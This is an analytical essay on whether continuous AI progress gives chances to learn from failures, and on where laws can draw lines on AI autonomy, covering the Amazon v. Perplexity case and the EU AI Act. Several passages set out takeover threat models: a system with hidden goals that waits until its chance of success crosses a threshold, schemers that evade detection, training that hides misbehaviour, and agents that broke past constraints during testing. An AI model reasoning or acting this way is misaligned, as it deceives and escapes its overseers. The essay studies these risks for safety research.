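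Describing a system as "autonomous, general and highly capable, all at once" helps predict whether it could find an unplanned way around a restriction, while the word "AGI" alone does not. A company deciding how strictly to isolate an agent would choose less well if it considered only one of the three properties. The company can use this description without first settling whether to call anything AGI.

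On the last test, Kapoor and Narayanan are right to disagree with anyone who expects a jump on the day someone announces AGI. Their argument doesn't count against Aguirre's categories, because he presents them as continuous. But he also expects that once AI systems are as good at AI research as human researchers, progress will speed up and may run away. This self-reinforcing process can begin without any jump in what the systems can do.

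## Does gradual progress mean that no step is decisive?

If AI can become far more capable in small steps, people may hope to correct mistakes along the way. Each new model would be only slightly more capable than the last, so its failures should be only slightly worse, and developers could fix them before building the next one. No single model would then have to be right the first time.

### One point in a series

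OpenAI bases its safety strategy on this idea. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If a jump lies ahead, it argues, developers can only practise for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. If there is no jump, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and studying how people use it.

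OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, and it doesn't claim that gradual progress guarantees safety. It expects that it may have to restrict some future models to trusted users, or release only the technologies those models develop.

Its example of the older, more cautious approach is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had worked on that release, objected that this gets the history wrong. The company released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, and he said none of this depended on expecting a jump. If he is right, holding a model back can be part of learning step by step, and someone who expects continuous progress has no general reason to release models sooner.

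In March 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* in a series whose pieces don't speak for the whole institute. The response points out that forecasters call progress continuous if it follows the trend extrapolated from past data, and that such a trend can be very steep. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to leave it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. Being able to predict such a change wouldn't make it manageable.

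Equally continuous trends can leave developers with different numbers of chances to learn from failures. Suppose that developers need six months to trace a serious failure to its cause, train a fix and find out whether it works. In METR's first study, the length of task that agents could finish doubled every seven months, so a tenfold increase took about 23 months, enough for nearly four rounds of learning. At the more recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase takes a year, enough for two rounds. If the length doubled every month, it would grow tenfold before developers had finished one round.

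OpenAI also hopes that more capable AI will help solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. But according to the reply, nobody knows how capable a system must be to solve it, or how capable it must be to cause a global catastrophe. AI could therefore become able to cause a catastrophe before it can solve the alignment problem, even if progress is continuous and passes through every level in between.

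### A ladder in the dark

Six months later, the same disagreement arose over the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental abilities, would kill everyone if it were built with anything like present methods. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is.

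Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that the book is "binary" while reality is much more continuous. He expects different skills to pass the human level at different times, so there will be no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. He also expects people to grow more powerful by using AI to defend themselves and to study how to control it. And he expects accidents of increasing size well before any system could kill everyone. He concludes that people have more than one chance to get it right, and that experience with AI so far does not suggest the ladder is a good comparison.

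Having climbed safely so far is only weak evidence that no rung is deadly, however. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one of the next hundred rungs is deadly, and has no idea which one it would be. After ten safe rungs, that chance has fallen only to 47 per cent. Barak's case therefore depends mainly on his other claim, that smaller accidents will give warning of larger ones.

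Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barak's post. He and Soares call the period when an AI is too weak to take over "Before" and the period when it could succeed "After". People can observe failures and learn from them in the first period, but in the second, as Yudkowsky put it, "failure kills the observer". He argued that methods developed in the first period still have to work in the second, even if the transition is continuous.

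The bicycle shop shows why he is right about this. Suppose the shop has £20,000 in the bank, and the owner raises the software's spending limit one pound at a time. If the software wastes £50, the owner finds the cause and changes a setting. If it wastes the whole £20,000, the shop closes. Nobody can name the smallest loss that would close the shop, because that depends on next week's sales and on whether the bank will lend. But the owner can use the lessons of a loss only if the shop survives it. It would be a continuum fallacy to conclude that every loss is another chance to learn because nobody can name the exact point at which the shop would close.

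Yudkowsky's point shows that the methods have to carry over, but it doesn't show that they won't. Another reader replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The two places differ in many ways, but few of them affect the machine.

### Barak's answer

Barak answered that if AI advances continuously, there are many stages between a failure that leaks someone's private data and one that kills everyone. Researchers can see which safety methods keep working as models grow, and learn from this how the methods will do at the next stage. In computer security, for example, AI might first match a top human expert of 2025, then a top team of hackers, and then the best national agencies. He expected sizeable gaps between these levels.

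In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a co-worker called Bob. Before making Bob dictator of the country, someone might make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a poor test because the townspeople can still beat Bob up or deny him the real job, which gives him a strong reason to behave.

Barak replied that there would be many generations of Bobs, each with more responsibility than the last. They would start as interns, then manage teams of other Bobs, and perhaps run a real town and then a province before any of them ran a country. For disaster to come without warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly, despite being imperfect at everything else. Barak considers this highly unlikely, though not impossible.

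He also rejected the idea that there is a single decisive test and that everything before it is practice. Developers already use AI in the real world, and they apply what they have learned to each new, slightly harder problem. He thinks the book's scenario would require one generation of models to acquire hidden goals, care only about taking over the world, regard later generations as allies and wait for them to act. He finds it more plausible that a tendency to act covertly would grow or shrink from one generation to the next, and that researchers would notice it long before superintelligence.

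Barak thinks current alignment methods will not be enough for much more capable systems, and that people may explain away the failures they see. In that case, he wrote, humanity would have had many chances and missed them all.

One commenter observed that Barak had accepted Yudkowsky's claim that methods must carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and was arguing that they can. That seems right, so the disagreement is about how much people will have learned by the time an AI is able to take over. Both sides can agree that such an AI differs in an important way from one that can't take over, even if no single model marks the boundary.

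### What has to change gradually?

Barak is right only if capabilities grow continuously and the damage from failures also grows gradually. The commenter just mentioned said that with present safety methods, the probability of a catastrophic failure changes continuously but the size of the failures does not.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the first model in a series has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that nobody can undo, the second a 2 per cent chance, and so on up to 10 per cent for the tenth. The risk rises in small, even steps. The chance of getting through the whole series is

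0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.90 ≈ 0.57

If nothing else goes wrong, people will see either ten models without a failure or a run of successes that ends in catastrophe, and in neither case will they have a smaller failure to learn from. If each model's worst accident instead cost ten times as much as the previous model's, a shop that could not survive a loss of £10,000 would first lose £10, £100 and £1,000.

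Damage could also stay at zero for a long time because a system is waiting. Suppose that a system with a hidden goal values a successful takeover at G, carrying on quietly at W and a failed attempt at F. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth pG + (1 − p)F to it, which equals the value of waiting when

p = (W − F) / (G − F)

If G is 100, W is 23 and F is 0, the system will not try to take over until its chance of success reaches 23 per cent. In an example from the comments on Barak's post, that chance rises by one percentage point a day. The system looks harmless for 22 days and tries to take over on the 23rd, although it is barely more capable than it was the day before.

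The same commenter imagined a careful company that makes the system overestimate its chances by five percentage points. The system would then act on day 18, when its real chance is 18 per cent, and the company would probably catch it and learn from the attempt. But if the system waits for a 99 per cent chance, the same overestimate leads to an attempt with a 94 per cent chance of success. The company would also have to know the system's threshold and how it estimates its chances, and the commenter doubted that anyone will be able to measure these well.

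Barak objected that this treats the AI as a single system that cares about nothing except taking over. Companies will run many copies of many models, and even if every copy calculates correctly, some may be caught. If each of a thousand copies independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being caught, there would be a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. But copies of one model may not be independent. If they all reason the same way about the same evidence, they may all decide to wait, and the thousand copies could give little more warning than one.

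The value of waiting, W, matters just as much. A system that expects its successors to share its goals can wait. One that expects its developer to replace it with a model that has other goals gains little by waiting, and might act with only a 10 per cent chance of success. Such attempts would fail nine times out of ten, giving people the kind of warning that Barak expects. Whether gradual progress brings warnings therefore depends partly on the systems' goals and expectations, which a chart of capabilities doesn't show.

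### One shot or several?

Clara Collier draws this inference most directly in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine Asterisk. If progress is continuous, whether slow or even fairly fast, she writes, "it follows that we’ll have more than one shot at the goal". She thinks the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot rests on an unstated assumption that present systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. That would make sense if AI went from subhuman to superhuman in one rapid leap, which she calls fast takeoff. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there.

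Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument doesn't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees. Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Yudkowsky in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noting that the AI in the book's story does not rapidly make itself more intelligent.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), which discusses the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Max Harms separates the question of whether earlier experience is useful from the question of how many attempts are available. Collier's argument joins the two. Harms imagines an asteroid on course for Earth, detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers have already launched many spacecraft, and much of what they know is relevant, but they still get only one attempt because a miss would be deadly and irreversible.

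Harms agrees that slower progress would help and that studying weaker systems will probably make researchers better at alignment. But he describes this as learning from failures at related and probably easier goals. If a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, researchers may learn something useful, but they will still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

The word "shot" can mean either of these things. People have already had thousands of shots if the word means any attempt to make an AI behave well. But if it means an attempt to align an AI that could take over the world, Harms is right that continuous progress doesn't give a second chance to anyone who fails the first time. A series of such systems wouldn't either, and one reader of Barak's post compared that situation to a game that people play every year but can lose only once.

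Harms's distinction also helps Collier. If the number of attempts is separate from the value of earlier experience, then having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely. Barak complains that the book dwells on accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft and never mentions the ones that succeeded. An engineer who has deflected fifty smaller asteroids would have good reason to be confident about the big one. Collier could therefore give up her claim about the number of attempts and keep most of her argument, which is that work on present systems makes success much more likely.

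Few people seem to believe that smooth progress is enough to make AI safe. In an exchange about *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill denied a critic's claim that he thinks things will be fine as long as the trend in capabilities doesn't change. He said he was arguing against near certainty of doom, not against a 10 per cent chance of it.

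### Continuous progress between unlike systems

In 2019, many people thought that systems like MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and video games by trial and error, would lead to AGI. A few years later, most of them were thinking about language models. The AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about whether this change was continuous. Byrnes recalled Greenblatt saying that it was, since MuZero and language models both use machine learning. This baffled Byrnes, who thinks the two are wildly different when it comes to alignment.

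Greenblatt answered that this was not quite his view. By "continuous" he meant mainly that the change caused no large break in measures such as test scores. He expects the same if developers ever go back to systems like MuZero, because they will build a mediocre AGI of that type before a good one. He also agreed that the two types can differ greatly in alignment. In his view, a transition can be continuous even if the systems before and after it differ in important ways.

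With that settled, they still disagreed about which methods would still work after the change. Greenblatt thinks several would transfer straightforwardly, including training on human ratings, studying a model's internal workings, and precautions that limit the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims. Byrnes expects the differences to matter more. Another participant suggested they stop using the word "continuous", and Greenblatt thought that was a good approach in cases like this.

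The exchange is a reason not to treat a smooth chart as evidence about safety. A chart of test scores plots whichever systems were best at each point in time, so it can rise steadily while developers replace one type of system with another. Someone who had studied only MuZero would have learned little about why a chatbot flatters its users, even if the scores showed no break between the two.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

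Greenblatt also commented on Barak's post, describing a case in which they might not. He calls an AI a schemer if it hides its real aims from the people who train and test it. Suppose that schemers above some capability level, X, can reliably avoid detection, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they differ in an important way from those that avoid detection.

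He considers this case fairly pessimistic but not far-fetched, and he agrees with Barak that researchers can probably study scheming in advance. He worries that they will do it badly, with too few models to examine and too little time. Barak accepts that scheming is among the hardest things to study, and adds that the useful lesson might be that the problem is getting worse.

A more ordinary difficulty arises when developers do see failures. Barak mentioned a paper in which he and others observed models acting covertly. One of his co-authors doubted that such failures will stay visible. A company notices a problem but invests too little in it until it interferes with the product. Since the company can't wait for a real solution, it trains the model until the problem is rare. The model is then usable, but the remaining misbehaviour is harder to detect. The process starts again when the company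 builds a more capable model. Measured failures may fall towards zero and look like progress, even though nobody has removed the cause.

A falling failure rate could therefore result from either real improvement or better concealment. This is a problem for Barak, who expects people to learn from the failures they see. The objection doesn't refute him, because it rests on a prediction about how companies will behave, and they could behave otherwise.

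The opposite view has its own problem with evidence. Barak calls it anti-empirical because its supporters can dismiss any good result as coming from systems too weak to be dangerous. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations, one reader gave two answers. The first was a near-zero failure rate on safety tests within a model's abilities, so that the model practically never lies in its written reasoning or deletes a user's code. The second was for humans to understand completely how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. The reader would still have been worried overall, but researchers could in principle achieve both results.

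Researchers could test the disagreement more directly by applying the safety methods that worked on one model, unchanged, to the next few, and publishing in advance how often they expect each model to fail. It would support Barak if the forecasts stayed accurate while capabilities grew a hundredfold, and his critics if the methods kept failing more often than predicted. The forecasts have to come first because developers can train a failure away once it appears, and then nobody will know whether the original method would have worked.

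To tell improvement from concealment, one team could train hidden goals into models of increasing ability while a second team looks for those goals using only methods that worked on weaker models. This would show roughly where Greenblatt's level X lies for those methods. It would be weaker evidence about schemers that arise by accident, since they may differ from those researchers make on purpose.

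Failed takeover attempts would also be evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which rapid but continuous progress can end in human extinction. He told Barak that he doesn't expect to see an AI scheme against its developer, take over the developer's data centre, and get caught before another AI succeeds. If he expected several such incidents, he would agree that people will have several opportunities to learn how to control systems that powerful.

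The break-ins by AI agents during testing in the summer of 2026 fit Barak's prediction that serious failures will come well before catastrophe. They reveal less about scheming, because many of the agents wrote openly in their reasoning that their actions were out of scope.

None of this evidence would come from an AI that really could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that researchers might trick a system into thinking it had the opportunity, but they argue that the step from a fake opportunity to a real one would still depend on an untested theory of how such a system thinks. They also grant that engineers who understand very well what they are building sometimes succeed on the first try under conditions they could not test, as some designers of space probes have.

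Such a theory has to cover the gap between the last system that researchers tested thoroughly and the first one that could take over. Continuous progress lets developers keep that gap small, but only if they build the systems in between and study each one before moving on. A company that relies on gradual progress for its safety therefore has a reason to take smaller steps and leave more time between them.

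## Can rules draw a line where the systems show none?

A company can decide to take smaller steps, but a lawmaker who wants every company to be careful has to say which systems a duty applies to. That usually means putting a cut-off between two systems that differ only slightly.

### A line that could have been elsewhere

Speed limits raise the same problem. Britain's Highway Code gives the stopping distance at 30 miles an hour as 23 metres, 9 while the driver reacts and 14 while the car brakes. At 40, the driver covers 12 metres before braking and needs another 24 to stop. If a child steps out 23 metres ahead, the driver at 30 just stops in time, while the driver at 40 reaches the child at about 29 miles an hour. That is a good reason to prefer 30 to 40 in a street where children play, but it doesn't favour 30 over 29 or 31.

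A lawmaker needs a reason to have a limit at all and a reason to put it within a certain range. One reason to have a limit is that drivers and police must know in advance what the law allows. Within the range, almost any point will do if everyone uses the same one.

The age of majority works similarly. Britain lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1970. Both ages are defensible, and the change didn't show that children and adults are the same. Age is poor evidence that someone can manage a mortgage, but anyone can check it. If officials tested each person's maturity instead, honest ones might make fewer mistakes than the age rule does, but others could fail people they disliked, as officials in the American South did with literacy tests for voters.

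The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended legal distinctions of this sort in LeRoy Fibre v. Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul Railway (1914). Sparks from a locomotive had burned flax that a company had stacked on its own land beside the track. Most of the Supreme Court held that the company could use its land as it liked and didn't have to guard against the railway's negligence. Holmes, writing separately, thought that distance could matter, and that an owner who stacked flax so close that even a well-run train would probably set fire to it should not be able to make the railway pay. He wasn't troubled that his view depended on differences of degree, because "the whole law does so as soon as it is civilized".

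In a 1928 dissent about a tax that exempted mortgages due within five years, Holmes wrote that any exact cut-off looks arbitrary by itself. But if there has to be one, he argued, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". This is close to Raffman's idea that a vague word has many permissible stopping places. Holmes's test also leaves room to object to an exact but unreasonable line, such as a speed limit of 90 miles an hour outside a school.

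### Exact rules and flexible standards

Lawyers call "no faster than 30 miles an hour" a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard. A rule settles in advance what is allowed, while a standard leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards.

Montana tried a standard in the 1990s, when its daytime law required only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. An officer ticketed a driver named Rudy Stanko for going 85 miles an hour but could not say what speed would have been acceptable. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the law down as too vague, and the legislature soon set a limit of 75.

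Holmes himself went too far in the other direction in 1927, when he wrote that a driver who could not otherwise tell whether a train was coming must stop at the crossing and get out to look. The Supreme Court retreated from this rule seven years later. Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to the car, so following the rule might be useless or even dangerous.

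Suppose the bicycle shop's software makes 1,000 payments a year, 20 of which are mistakes that the owner would stop if asked. The owner could set a rule that he must approve every payment above £500. If that covers 100 payments, including 15 of the mistakes, the rule leads to 85 needless checks and lets five bad payments through, which makes 90 errors. The owner could instead set a standard, under which the software refers any payment that seems unusually risky. If the software judges 95 per cent of both good and bad payments correctly, it makes 50 errors, but at 90 per cent it makes 100. The standard leads to fewer errors than the rule only if the software is more than 91 per cent accurate. If letting one bad payment through is as bad as making fifty needless checks, the standard does better than the rule above about 83 per cent.

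The rule is easier to evade than the standard. Someone can split a payment of £900 into two of £450, and a model trying to finish a job may do this without intending to deceive. Under the standard, splitting the payment would itself look risky. However, the owner and the software's seller could argue for months about whether a payment had seemed "unusually risky", but not about whether it was above £500. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule takes more work to write and a standard more work to apply, so rules save work overall where the same situation comes up often. That favours rules for routine payments and standards for rare events, such as an agent's first attempt to get round a restriction.

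### "Varying levels of autonomy"

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, applies to machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". In practice this sets a low minimum, although it sounds like a scale with no cut-off. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs a person's input but produces its own output has enough autonomy to count. Plain chat, number 0 in the shop, therefore meets the requirement as clearly as number 10.

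A system must also infer how to produce its output. This requirement excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, such as one that emails customers each month if their payments are late. The guidelines warn against applying the definition mechanically, and they treat a system's level of autonomy as important when its provider plans human oversight.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* says that the demarcation between agents and other AI is "blurry and still evolving", and that agents are not a separate legal category. The Commission's reason for not creating a category is that the existing definitions already cover agents. It doesn't infer from the blurry boundary that agents need no extra care, so it doesn't commit the continuum fallacy. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when officials designate it as posing systemic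 risk, which brings further duties. The Commission calls these views preliminary.

The Act's strictest duties short of a ban depend mainly on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it only gives a person the ranking. The shop's number 10, which orders stock and pays suppliers, is probably not high-risk, although it acts on its own. The EU therefore doesn't have to define "agent", and a seller can't escape a duty by calling an agent an assistant. But an agent can do a lot of damage in a line of business that the Act doesn't list as high-risk.

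Classifying systems by their purpose gives sellers a reason to disclaim that purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system still counts as high-risk if the provider's terms of service exclude high-risk uses but its examples or advertising promote them. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the Commission's draft also deals with human involvement and with "complex or agentic systems".

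### Does a shopping agent stand in for its user?

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose Assistant can shop for users. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, wrote on Amazon's behalf that agents must identify themselves in its store and that Comet was posing as Google's Chrome browser. Kaba also accused Perplexity of releasing a new version within 24 hours to bypass Amazon's block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly disguised the Assistant in response to the block.

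Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet agent. Amazon argued in its complaint that criminals could hijack the agent to steal customers' data, and that Comet spoils a shopping experience Amazon has spent decades curating (quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*). Perplexity responded publicly that Amazon did not believe in people's right to have "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

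In that answer, Perplexity claimed that a customer who sends a helper is still the one shopping, which could be true however much the helper differs from the customer. This isn't a continuum argument, because it doesn't rely on the agent and the customer being too alike for anyone to draw a line between them. But it is a weak reply to the demand for identification, since a store can admit customers' assistants and still ask them to say who they are. A better reply is that the label would have let Amazon shut the agent out, so asking for it was more than a request for honesty.

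In court, Perplexity came closer to a continuum argument. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at the checkout. This suggests a short sorites series, in which a browser first displays the page, then fills in the form, then also chooses the product and clicks "buy". The argument would be that Apple doesn't enter Amazon's computers when Safari fills in the form, and choosing and buying is only slightly different, so Perplexity doesn't enter them either. That argument would fail, because choosing and buying might be the change that matters. Amazon replied that autonomous action goes beyond what a traditional browser does.

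Perplexity also told the court that the Assistant is mere software with no intent of its own, which is hard to reconcile with its public description of the Assistant as an "employee". Both descriptions attribute the purchase to the user, but for opposite reasons. An employee acts on someone's behalf by understanding what they want, whereas if the software has no intent, only the user could have intended the purchase.

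In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts, though she indicated that the question was close. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. At the June hearing, the judges challenged the comparison with ordinary browsers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). One of them, Eric Tung, said that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

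The Ninth Circuit nevertheless decided for Perplexity on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The judges accepted that the Assistant seems to do more than collect data passively, and found that neither side's main precedent was a perfect match. They relied on the federal law against hacking, not on an argument from small steps. That law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The Assistant is a tool and not a person under that law, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

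The line therefore depends on the route that messages take. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises developers that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built its product. If two agents bought the same things in the same way, one through the customer's own computer and the other from a company's data centre, the company behind the second would run a greater legal risk. This is an odd place to draw a line for someone worried that an agent will buy the wrong thing, but it makes more sense in a criminal law. The judges feared that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users into accomplices, and American courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

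The ruling also leaves a vague boundary. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether, on other facts, Perplexity's control of the Assistant could amount to entering Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the opinion leaves open liability for agents with greater autonomy. But an agent's autonomy from its user does not necessarily mean the company controls it, since an agent that ignores its user may be following the company's instructions or nobody's. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry group complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is answerable.

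Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, saying the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for potentially destructive agents (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). These rulings concern only a temporary order, and the August opinion sent the case back to the trial court.

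### A ban at the top of the scale

Some proposals would restrict only the most autonomous systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, so developers should stop short of full autonomy. They think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

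They say that autonomy lies on a sliding scale, and divide it into five levels:

- a simple processor, whose output has no effect on what the program does next;
- a router, which chooses between paths that a programmer wrote;
- a tool call, where the model chooses a tool and its settings;
- a multi-step agent, which also decides what to do next and when to stop;
- a fully autonomous agent, which writes and runs new code.

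The paper's text defines the top level more narrowly than this list does, as a system that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Number 3 in the shop writes a short program to add up debts and runs it in an isolated space. It is fully autonomous according to the list, but not under the text's definition, provided that the isolation works. The narrower definition is more sensible, since a rule based on the broader one would forbid a harmless calculation and nearly every coding agent in use.

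Even the narrower version has borderline cases, because "capable of" can depend on how strong the constraints are. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past their constraints. A developer could therefore move a system into the forbidden category unintentionally by putting a stronger model into an unchanged scaffold.

This vagueness doesn't defeat the proposal. An agent with an unrestricted command line and internet access is clearly on one side of the line, and a chatbot without tools is clearly on the other. A regulator could ban systems like the first and require developers of doubtful ones to prove that their constraints hold.

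A more serious objection is that steadily rising risk doesn't show where to draw the line. If each level is riskier than the last, the same reasoning could support a ban on multi-step agents, or on tools. But Mitchell and colleagues have a reason to draw the line at the fifth level, where the model takes on a new causal role. At the fourth level, people determine which functions exist, and the model chooses among them. At the fifth, the model can write a function that nobody planned, including one that removes a restriction, which could make earlier safeguards useless.

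A legal line based on whether an agent writes code is still poorly placed for some harms. An agent that can transfer money through a fixed tool could empty a shop's account without writing any code. The shop's owner would need a separate spending limit, whatever the law said about code.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, chooses the upper end for a different reason. The article covers who may halt a running AI system, on what evidence and by what means. Perez accepts that autonomy "admits of degrees", from tools that propose an action to systems that run continuously unless a person overrides them. The article concentrates on systems with at most an occasional human overseer because those are the hardest to stop. Unlike a train, a capable agent may also work against an attempt to stop it.

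Perez proposes that the law require a working means of stopping an agentic system at every site where someone could halt it, such as its model, tools or cloud service. Public authorities would have emergency powers over the infrastructure, and supervisors would have access to the evidence needed to justify a stop. These duties require some way to decide doubtful cases, but not an exact point at which an overseer becomes "occasional". In doubtful cases, the difficulty of stopping the system is a better guide than its autonomy score.

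The article's comparison with railways suggests how to choose an exact limit where one is necessary. Regulators can't shorten the distance a train needs to brake, but they can set a speed at which that distance is safe. Similarly, they could limit how much an agent may do before someone can stop it. If the shop's software can spend £200 a minute and the owner needs ten minutes to notice a fault and cut off access, a fault could cost £2,000. An owner who can afford to lose only £500 should cap spending at exactly £50 a minute, even though an agent that spends £51 is not a different kind of system.

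### Below the line

A driver who hits a cyclist at 29 miles an hour on an icy road can't prove that the speed was safe by pointing to the limit of 30, which only makes higher speeds illegal. People who treat a legal cut-off as a boundary between danger and safety make the opposite mistake to the continuum fallacy. They take a sharp line in the law as evidence of an equally sharp difference in the world.

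The EU's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. The delay doesn't make a biased hiring system any safer. The draft guidelines also state that a system's appearance among the Commission's examples doesn't make its use lawful, because other laws still apply.

Perplexity's victory also gives it only limited protection, because the ruling leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point to the data company hiQ, which won an appeal in 2022 over whether collecting public LinkedIn profiles was hacking. A trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

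Lower levels of autonomy also carry risks. Mitchell and colleagues stress that some, such as false answers, come from the underlying model and are present at every level. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system, and stops were more common for more autonomous systems. For harms such as deepfakes and biased risk scores, someone often could have intervened but had no clear legal authority to do so. The figures depend on which incidents people report and on how well the models classified them, but they don't support the idea that only highly autonomous systems need laws on stopping them.

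Most of the harm can come from systems below a well-chosen line. Suppose that 20 agents above the line each have a 20 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, and that 1,000 below it each have a 1 per cent chance. On average, the group above would have about four accidents a year and the group below about ten, although each agent below is twenty times safer. A regulator who banned the agents above the line would prevent less than a third of the expected accidents.

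The line can also change which systems developers build. If agents above a certain level need a licence, some developers will build products just below that level, and the group allowed without a licence will become riskier than it was when regulators studied it. Regulators would need to keep collecting accident reports from that group and move the line if the reports got worse. The shop's owner should likewise look through some of the payments under £500, especially if many of them are for £499.
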